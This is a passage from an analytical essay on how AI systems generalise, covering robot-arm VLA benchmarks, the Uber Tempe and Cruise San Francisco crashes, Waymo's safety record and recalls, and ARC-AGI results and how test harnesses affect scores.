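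| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | Standard plus over 20,000 varied demonstrations | 10,030 | 79.5% |
| JAM, best version | Standard | 1,506 | 81.1% |

JAM's score comes from a sample of about 15% of the tasks, and sampling alone makes it uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Scores for the same model can differ much more between laboratories. The model MemoryVLA scores 70.2% in the comparison by Yin and colleagues and 55.0% in the one by Shi and colleagues. The rise from 15.6% to the high 70s is far too large for sampling or differences between laboratories to explain, but the order of the top few models is unreliable.

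This progress counts against the claim that VLAs can only memorise, and it shows that varied robot data are not the only remedy. SimpleMemVLA succeeded in 68.4% of the tasks with a changed starting pose, more than twice the rate of the OpenVLA-OFT model retrained on varied demonstrations. The retrained model was still better when the camera was moved, at 92.8% against 76.9%.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. They kept one model's design and demonstrations the same, but trained it to predict features of a future image instead of generating the image itself. Success rose from 92.9% to 96.8% on standard LIBERO and from 65.3% to 80.0% on the sample of altered tasks. Two networks trained on the same narrow demonstrations can differ greatly in how far they generalise, as Cobbe and colleagues also found with CoinRun.

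The standard benchmark can miss such differences. Another model in the same study, FastWAM, scored 97.0% on standard LIBERO, about the same as the improved model, but only 55.3% on the altered tasks. A laboratory that chose between the two by their standard LIBERO scores would have picked the one that was 25 points worse on the altered tasks. The problem lies partly in the models and partly in the research community's choice of measure, since researchers kept ranking systems on a test that could no longer tell them apart.

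Yin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a VLA can use what it sees instead of a memorised sequence. In one simulated task, the robot covers coloured blocks and then has to uncover them in a given order. When the researchers spliced in video from another attempt, in which the red block had gone under a different cover, the robot chose that cover. In a counting task, hiding one completed movement from the video lowered the model's count by exactly one, while hiding irrelevant parts had no such effect. No training example contained edited video, so the model could not have memorised the right responses.

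### Tests on physical arms

Results were weaker on real robots. Yin and colleagues trained their model on 180 real demonstrations of the block-covering task and 308 of a task in which the robot must return a block to its original place. It succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts at the covering task and 28 of 40 at the return task. The failures came mainly from poor grasps. Even after a failed grasp, the model could identify which covers hid the blocks, so physical skill limited it more than memory did on these tasks.

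Feng and colleagues report that passing on fewer image tokens also helped a small VLA on a physical robot, unexpectedly raising its success rate under unfamiliar conditions by 28.6%. This may be because a model with fewer tokens receives less irrelevant background, which would fit Xing and colleagues' account of shortcuts.

Some developers have already changed how they collect data. According to Xing and colleagues, the teams behind π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and instead held some factors fixed, such as the set of tasks or the type of robot, while deliberately varying others. That should produce robots that cope with changes in the factors the teams varied.

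A home would be a much harder test than either the altered benchmarks or these tabletop experiments, because many things would change together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each pair, and found that it consistently did worse than it would if the effects of the two changes were independent. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of ordinary attempts and in 60% with either change alone. If the effects were independent, it would succeed in 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 40% of attempts with both.

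The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how a move to a new room might affect success rates. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56% of tasks with a moved camera, 32% with a new starting pose and 74% with a changed layout. If these effects were independent, its success rate with all three changes would be about 14%. For SimpleMemVLA, the same estimate is about 43%, compared with 97.5% on the original benchmark. Both estimates are probably too high if three changes interact as badly as pairs did, and a new room would also differ in ways not covered by the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus.

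## Self-driving cars: situations nobody specified in advance

The altered robot-arm benchmarks varied a scene in seven ways that researchers had chosen, but a car on a public road meets variations that nobody chose in advance. In 2019 Chollet listed fully self-driving cars among the systems that increasingly need robustness and flexibility. A car that could drive anywhere would need broad generalisation, the ability to cope with situations its developers did not foresee.

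Self-driving cars typically combine neural networks, which recognise objects and predict how they will move, with rules that engineers write. A failure can therefore come from a gap in the training data or from a rule that leaves something out. Incomplete rules contributed heavily to the two accidents described below.

### Many situations, each of them rare

An engineer might start by giving a self-driving car the objective of reaching its destination promptly without hitting anything or breaking a traffic law. This objective soon needs exceptions. The car should stop at a red light unless a police officer waves it through, and stay out of the oncoming lane unless a fallen tree blocks its own. The engineer can add each exception after thinking of it or after a test car encounters it, but can't check that the list is complete.

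An example with invented numbers shows why more test driving doesn't cover every situation. Suppose 10,000 kinds of unusual situation each come up once in 10 million miles, and another 100,000 kinds each come up once in a billion miles. After 50 million miles, the test cars have met all but about 70 of the more common kinds, but only about 5% of the rarer ones. They still meet a new kind of situation about every 10,000 miles.

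Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If the average trip were 5 miles long and a new kind of situation came up once every 10,000 miles, the fleet would meet about 250 of them a week. Most would be harmless, and a general rule, such as slowing down for anything unfamiliar in the road, would deal with many of the others. But designers can't tell in advance where their general rules will fail.

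Sometimes people at the company know that a situation occurs, but the software still isn't properly designed to handle it. This happened before the first fatal accident involving a self-driving test car and a pedestrian.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her in the last six seconds before the crash.

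To predict where an object would go, Uber's software put it in a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and usually gave it a typical goal for that class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed. It gave unidentified objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

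| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
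| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software gave her a new label, it was left with only one position for her, which wasn't enough to tell which way she was moving. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

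The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. Its design assumed that an object's class reliably indicates where the object will go, and this assumption failed.

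The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule delayed braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its designers made the software wait for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

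Immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it less severe. The car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was roughly 22.4 metres away. If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed on impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.4) ≈ 7.7 metres per second

or about 17 mph. The real figure would have been higher, because brakes take time to reach full force. The designers had made hard braking depend on whether it would prevent a collision, and had given no weight to how fast the car would be going if it hit someone.

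Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's test cars had also driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. In Chollet's terms, a person crossing away from a crosswalk was a known unknown that the designers had not adequately covered.

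The problem was also fairly easy to fix. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the accident, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. Uber ran this test itself, on an accident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence about how the new version would handle other surprises.

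The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. In autumn 2017 the company had cut each car's crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings of its operators.

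Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

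The woman had taken methamphetamine, and the NTSB listed her crossing as a contributing factor. But designers of a car for city streets must expect some people to cross carelessly. They must also expect experimental software to make mistakes, so they need attentive operators and a separate braking system. In Tempe, the software made a foreseeable kind of mistake, and neither safeguard was working.

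### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

A later accident involved a combination of events that was much harder to foresee. On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a car driven by a human hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped for an instant, then drove on about six metres with her underneath.

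In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid hitting the woman. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before. Attentive human drivers take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, so a person would probably have hit her too.

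The taxi's software was already tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths suggested that they might collide. But the software only checked whether either would cross the taxi's own path. It did not consider what would happen if they hit each other, which Exponent counted as a contributing factor.

Exponent's main finding concerns how the car responded after the collision. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on its estimate of how serious the impact was. The car made an emergency stop after the most serious impacts, and otherwise pulled over in the outermost lane to get away from moving traffic.

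The estimate depended partly on which part of the car had made contact, which the software calculated from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was lying down, and the laser sensors that supplied these positions detected only her raised leg, towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front of the taxi had hit her, and made the car pull over.

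The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. The car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified or tracked them.

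Pulling over after a collision makes sense only if nobody is under the car. Cruise's rule to pull over was reasonable for ordinary collisions, but the software could not reliably tell when the rule no longer served its purpose. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A person doesn't need a special rule about side impacts to do this.

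Cruise had anticipated that its software might fail to recognise a person, so when choosing a response to a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that the unreliable classification did not contribute to the dragging, unlike in Tempe, where it was central. The precaution did not help when the software had the person's position wrong.

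After the accident, Cruise's managers made the consequences worse for the company. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. In several meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the accident without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from watching it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks later.

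Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators for its report. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and large parts of its analysis are blacked out. The timings come from the car's recordings, so they are probably more reliable than employees' recollections of the meetings.

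### Counting miles between takeovers

For years, the best-known public measure of progress in self-driving was miles per disengagement. California required companies that tested cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver had to take over or the software gave up control. Journalists divided each company's mileage by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

The number of miles a self-driving car travels between human takeovers depends heavily on where it drives. A hypothetical car might need a takeover once every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 1,000 miles in a city centre.

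| Share of miles in the city centre | Takeovers per 100,000 miles | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 6,900 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 16,800 |

The car is the same in every row, but its score varies nearly ninefold. A company could raise its ranking by driving more easy miles, from which engineers learn the least about unusual situations.

Takeovers also depend partly on judgement. A safety driver who waits to see whether the software will cope, rather than taking over at the first doubt, improves the score but makes the test riskier. Companies also had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safe driving, and a company that judged its software leniently could report fewer. Cruise and Waymo both criticised the measure in 2020, although they usually did well on it.

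The measure becomes meaningless once a company removes the safety driver, because nobody is in the car to take over. California's DMV proposed rules in 2025 that put more emphasis on system failures, cars stuck in traffic and hard braking. Attention has otherwise moved to crashes per mile, a much better measure of whether the cars are safe. A company can't improve its crash rate by telling a safety driver to wait before taking over, although it can still choose where and when its cars drive.

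### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo's record is the strongest evidence that software assembled in this way can drive well. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported Waymo's claim that, over 170 million miles without a human driver, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That presumably means about 92% fewer such crashes per mile. In an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

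Waymo compares its own crashes per mile with rates for human drivers in the same cities, which it derives from police records. Its researchers adjust for the kinds of streets its cars drive on and for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. A comparison of raw counts would be unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi company has to report even minor contacts, while two drivers with a scratched bumper may drive away. But Waymo can suspend its service in a storm, when many people still have to drive home, and this may favour it in the comparison.

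Waymo's staff did the analysis and chose the adjustments, which is a reason for caution. But errors in the adjustments are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference. The evidence for fewer injuries in the places and conditions where Waymo operates is good.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker because deaths are rare. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would be expected to have about two deaths in 170 million miles. By luck, it would have none about 13% of the time. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a fleet could beat it and still be less safe than a careful driver.

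Self-driving cars have an advantage with familiar hazards that demand constant attention, such as children running out from behind parked cars. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the taxi detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which removed nearly 90% of its kinetic energy. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators have been examining the accident.

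### Floods, school buses and closed roads

Crash rates leave out mistakes that happen not to injure anyone. Some of these mistakes appear in recalls, in which a company notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of a safety defect. The remedy for a self-driving car is usually new software.

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still let it drive into the water on faster roads. The designers had therefore at least partly anticipated standing water, but had not ensured that the car would stop when the water was too deep to cross.

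According to Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and tightening its restrictions on driving in bad weather. These changes made the fleet safer without improving any car's ability to judge a flood. Waymo was still working on a full software fix when the recall became public.

People also drive into floods, sometimes fatally, but one driver's mistake reveals little about what other drivers would do. Cars in a fleet share software, so they may all have the same flaw. The regulator estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the defect. Shared software also means that a correction can reach every car at once, and Waymo's interim update reached them all within a day.

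IBTimes UK mentions complaints that Waymo's cars failed to yield to school buses in Austin, where drivers must stop while children get on and off. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025, but the school district reported further violations after the company had updated the cars. The situation was foreseeable, since stopped school buses are a standard part of American driving tests.

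In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones. Motor1 counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* says cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo again limited the situations its cars would face, this time by keeping them off freeways while it worked on the software.

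Waymo described that restriction as voluntary, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". It adds that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car holding back traffic. It also describes a further recall, for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The article is a second-hand summary and may describe a later episode than the one Waymo called voluntary.

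In Deep Learning with Python, Chollet compares the upkeep of language models to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers patch one failure after another without fixing the underlying problem. Waymo's recalls are weaker evidence of this pattern than they seem, because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will find rare failures even if it handles nearly every unusual situation well. To judge whether the cars are getting better at handling novelty, one would need the rate of new kinds of failure per mile, which recalls don't provide. The repeated school-bus violations support Chollet's comparison better than the variety of recalls does, because the same failure returned after a repair.

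### A bounded task with help at a distance

Waymo's cars generalise far beyond what a stored list of situations could cover. They operate in about ten American cities, and no two trips involve the same pattern of pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans. Much of this ability is local generalisation over a very wide range, like KataGo's skill at ordinary Go. But traffic also produces situations that nobody at Waymo listed, and the low injury rate suggests the cars handle most of them acceptably.

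Waymo's cars operate within limits that people set. The company decides which streets they use and in what weather, and it can withdraw them from a type of road that causes trouble. Its staff can also advise a car remotely. Each of these measures reduces the number of situations the software must handle alone, so a low crash rate is evidence about the whole system, including the people.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed how much robotaxis can depend on remote staff. Robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, IBTimes UK reports. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. With lights out across much of the city, the cars sent so many requests at once that staff could not answer them quickly. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions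 with dark lights that day.

The designers had prepared for dark traffic lights, and in most cases this worked. They had not allowed for thousands of lights going dark on the same evening. A request to staff that is sensible for one car overwhelms them when many cars make it at once. The stranded cars also did not affect Waymo's crash rate, because a car that blocks a junction without hitting anything counts as safe.

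Someone who mainly wants fewer injuries may reasonably accept limits on where the cars drive and their reliance on human advice. Both are sound ways to run a taxi service, and a city does not need its taxis to have general ability. A developer who claimed broad generalisation would also have to show that the cars kept their low crash rate in an unfamiliar city or on a newly opened type of road, with little new mapping or engineering and few calls for help.

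## ARC-AGI: tests designed to resist shortcuts

Nobody controls which situations a taxi fleet meets, so its record is an awkward measure of how well software handles novelty. In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to measure this directly. Its puzzles are meant to be new to both the system being tested and its developers. The test is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and has two successors. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs all three tests and holds yearly contests on them.

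### How the puzzles work

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, most puzzles have three to five example pairs, and the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

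The invented puzzle below has only one row per grid. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is blank.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 0 5 0 0 0 0 | 3 3 0 3 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 2 2 2 0 0 0 | 2 0 2 2 2 0 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 1 0 6 6 0 1 0 1 | 6 0 6 6 0 6 0 6 |
| Test | 4 0 4 0 4 0 8 8 | ? |

In the first example, everything takes the colour 3. That could be because 3 is the leftmost colour, the most common colour, the lowest digit or the colour of the longest block. The second example rules out the leftmost colour, which is 4. The third rules out the most common colour and the lowest digit, since either would have turned everything into 1s. That leaves the colour of the longest block, so the answer is 8 0 8 0 8 0 8 8. A program that used any of the other three rules would have answered 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 4.

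Few people would think of the lowest-digit rule, because they would see colours, which have no order. A program that reads the grid as digits might find that rule as easily as any other.

The puzzle requires some knowledge, such as the idea that touching cells of one colour form an object. Chollet tried to restrict this to "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, goals, counting and geometry that developmental psychologists find in young children. He left out words and facts about the world so that nobody could get a high score through education or a large collection of text. Each puzzle also has only a few examples, so a lookup table would have almost nothing to store.

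Developers can practise on public puzzles, but ARC Prize keeps others hidden. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation announces record scores only on the hidden sets, in case developers have fitted their systems to the public ones. Developers also can't run a generator to produce more of the hidden puzzles, as they can with CoinRun's levels.

ARC Prize gives human performance as 100%, meaning that people can solve every puzzle, though a typical person would score well below that. Two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. The average test-taker scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and paid online workers averaged 77% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles.

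### How developers raised the scores

One approach was to search through possible programs. A developer writes a list of grid operations, such as rotating the grid, recolouring an object or finding the longest block. The computer runs combinations of these operations on the example pairs and keeps any that produce all the right outputs.

With 100 operations, there are 100² = 10,000 two-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second can test them all in a hundredth of a second. Five-step programs number 10 billion and take nearly three hours, and six-step programs take more than eleven days. Vahdati and colleagues report that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps, which left them open to this kind of search. The developer also supplies much of the intelligence by choosing useful operations after studying the public puzzles.

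Developers also generated practice puzzles in the same style. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to score 24%. The hidden puzzles were still new to its system, but it had already trained on many puzzles of the same type.

Some entries relied less on prior practice. In test-time training, a network adjusts its parameters using the examples in each test puzzle, so some of the learning happens during the test, as Chollet had wanted. The best open-source entry of 2024 scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 this way. ARC Prize also gave an award to CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

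The biggest jump in scores came from computing power. In December 2024 OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. By Chollet's account, it scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 a puzzle, so spending at least 100 times as much raised the score by 12 percentage points. The cost of the more expensive run is uncertain, since Vahdati and colleagues put o3's cost at $4,500 a puzzle.

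### Is brute force a shortcut?

Chollet considers success through enormous computation a shortcut because a system can try a huge number of candidates without any good idea of which are promising. This works when there are few enough candidates to try and the examples show which ones are right. It should stop working when puzzles need more steps, as the arithmetic above suggests. A person who has understood a rule can usually follow it through a few extra steps with little more effort.

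His 2019 formula divides skill by built-in knowledge and experience but leaves out computing power, so someone could fairly object that he added this condition after the machine had passed. However, the same paper already discussed the efficient use of computation, time and energy in a separate section. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots every score against its cost, so readers can judge how much cost matters.

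Cost alone is also a poor sign of brute force. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for rules without a neural network, and relies on search far more openly than o3 did. It solved 13.3% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and about $0.000035 of computing per puzzle.

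The objection was reasonable for o3's 88%, but it largely no longer applies to later models on ARC-AGI-1. By early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% at $1.88. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the fall in cost to running fewer attempts in parallel, and treat this as a reason not to be too impressed. This seems to count in the models' favour instead, since a model that gets the same score from fewer attempts depends less on brute force.

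Chollet announced a second version of ARC-AGI in 2022, two years before o3's result. The timing partly answers the complaint behind the AI effect, that critics make the test harder whenever a machine passes it. The second version's designers did study what had beaten the first and wrote puzzles to resist it, but a test meant to exclude shortcuts has to change when people find one. The change would be unfair only if ordinary people couldn't solve the new puzzles either, or if no result could ever count as success.

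### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to over 90%

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning. A step often depends on the result of the previous one, and a rule may change with the context. A harder version of the invented puzzle might use the longest block's colour if the row starts with a blank and the shortest block's colour otherwise, then reverse the row.

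The table gives some of the scores since then. The contest entries ran on limited hardware without internet access.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Not given |
| 2025 contest | NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | 54% | $30 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
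| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Not given |
| 2026 contest | Fields Model | 91.25% | Not given |

At first, the results supported Chollet's suspicion of brute force. The released version of o3 solved almost none of the new puzzles, though it used far less computing power than the preview. Scores then passed 90% within about 14 months.

This result makes a claim in *Deep Learning with Python* out of date. Chollet prints a simple puzzle in the book and writes that no leading language model or vision-language model can solve it, because it doesn't correspond to anything in the model's training. He calls a language model "helpless" in such cases, but a model that solves 92.5% of hidden puzzles of this kind is not helpless with them. The book also describes a trained network as a fixed database from which a prompt retrieves stored patterns. That description fits a model that answers immediately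 better than one that writes out possible rules, checks them against the examples and starts again when they fail.

In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues drew a similar conclusion too early. Every type of system had scored two to three times lower on the second version of ARC-AGI than on the first, and they took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining reasoning steps. Five months later, the drop had almost disappeared for the best model.

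The contest result is harder to attribute to unlimited spending. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures.

Familiarity with the format could still explain part of the improvement. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on the contest's public leaderboard. A network that small can't store much knowledge about the world, so a system can probably solve a third of the puzzles with abilities that have little other use. The scores above 90% may reflect both real flexibility and a lot of specialised practice, and the test can't measure how much each contributed.

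### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of short turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. In the older puzzles, by contrast, the solver receives all the relevant information at the start.

A player with unlimited moves might win by moving aimlessly, so the score depends partly on how many actions each level took. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the median is 20 and a model needs 60, the model gets only part of the credit. This scoring method is closer to Chollet's formula than the older tests were, because each action gives the player experience. Calculation between actions does not lower the score.

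OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% by this standard.

The first results were below 1% for both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's review of 160 games they played. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's usual set-up and 99.9% on a different one.

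### Two harnesses, two scores

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the test and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could consult its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

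OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and has an obvious interest in higher scores.

ARC Prize then tested both arrangements on hidden games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Its Provider Adapter also uses the memory features the model's maker designed for it. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's scores at different reasoning settings and the cost of each complete run to the nearest $100.

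| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

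Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than its best score on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none. ARC Prize does not explain this result, but perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its working into its notes, which the harness keeps.

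Arguably, 99.9% is the truer measure of Astra's ability. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason. The adapter also contains nothing about the games. OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products, so they are not the kind of built-in knowledge that, in Chollet's account, a developer uses to produce skill at one task.

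ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which provides all the information needed to solve each game. The model only has to decide what to write down, and choosing what to remember is arguably part of learning an unfamiliar game. The Standard harness also lets readers compare different companies' models under the same conditions. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

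Results from December 2026, as Faisal reports them, have the same pattern.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores with adapters are now too close to the maximum to distinguish the models, while the Standard scores differ by more than 30 points. A score of 81.2% without the maker's memory features also makes it hard to attribute the whole advance to the adapter. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for open-source entries with a score of 72.56%.

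### How quickly Astra learned the games

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when the models won, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. Learning a new game in fewer moves than most people is roughly what Chollet said a skilled but narrow system could not do.

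In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze-like game with guards, the model first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and a program that checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize (2026) describes a contest entry, The Duck, that used a small open model to play in a similar way. In Chollet's IQ-test example, the credit belonged to the engineer who wrote the program, whereas Astra wrote its own after encountering the game. The human testers had no such tools, so their results are not comparable with Astra's in this test.

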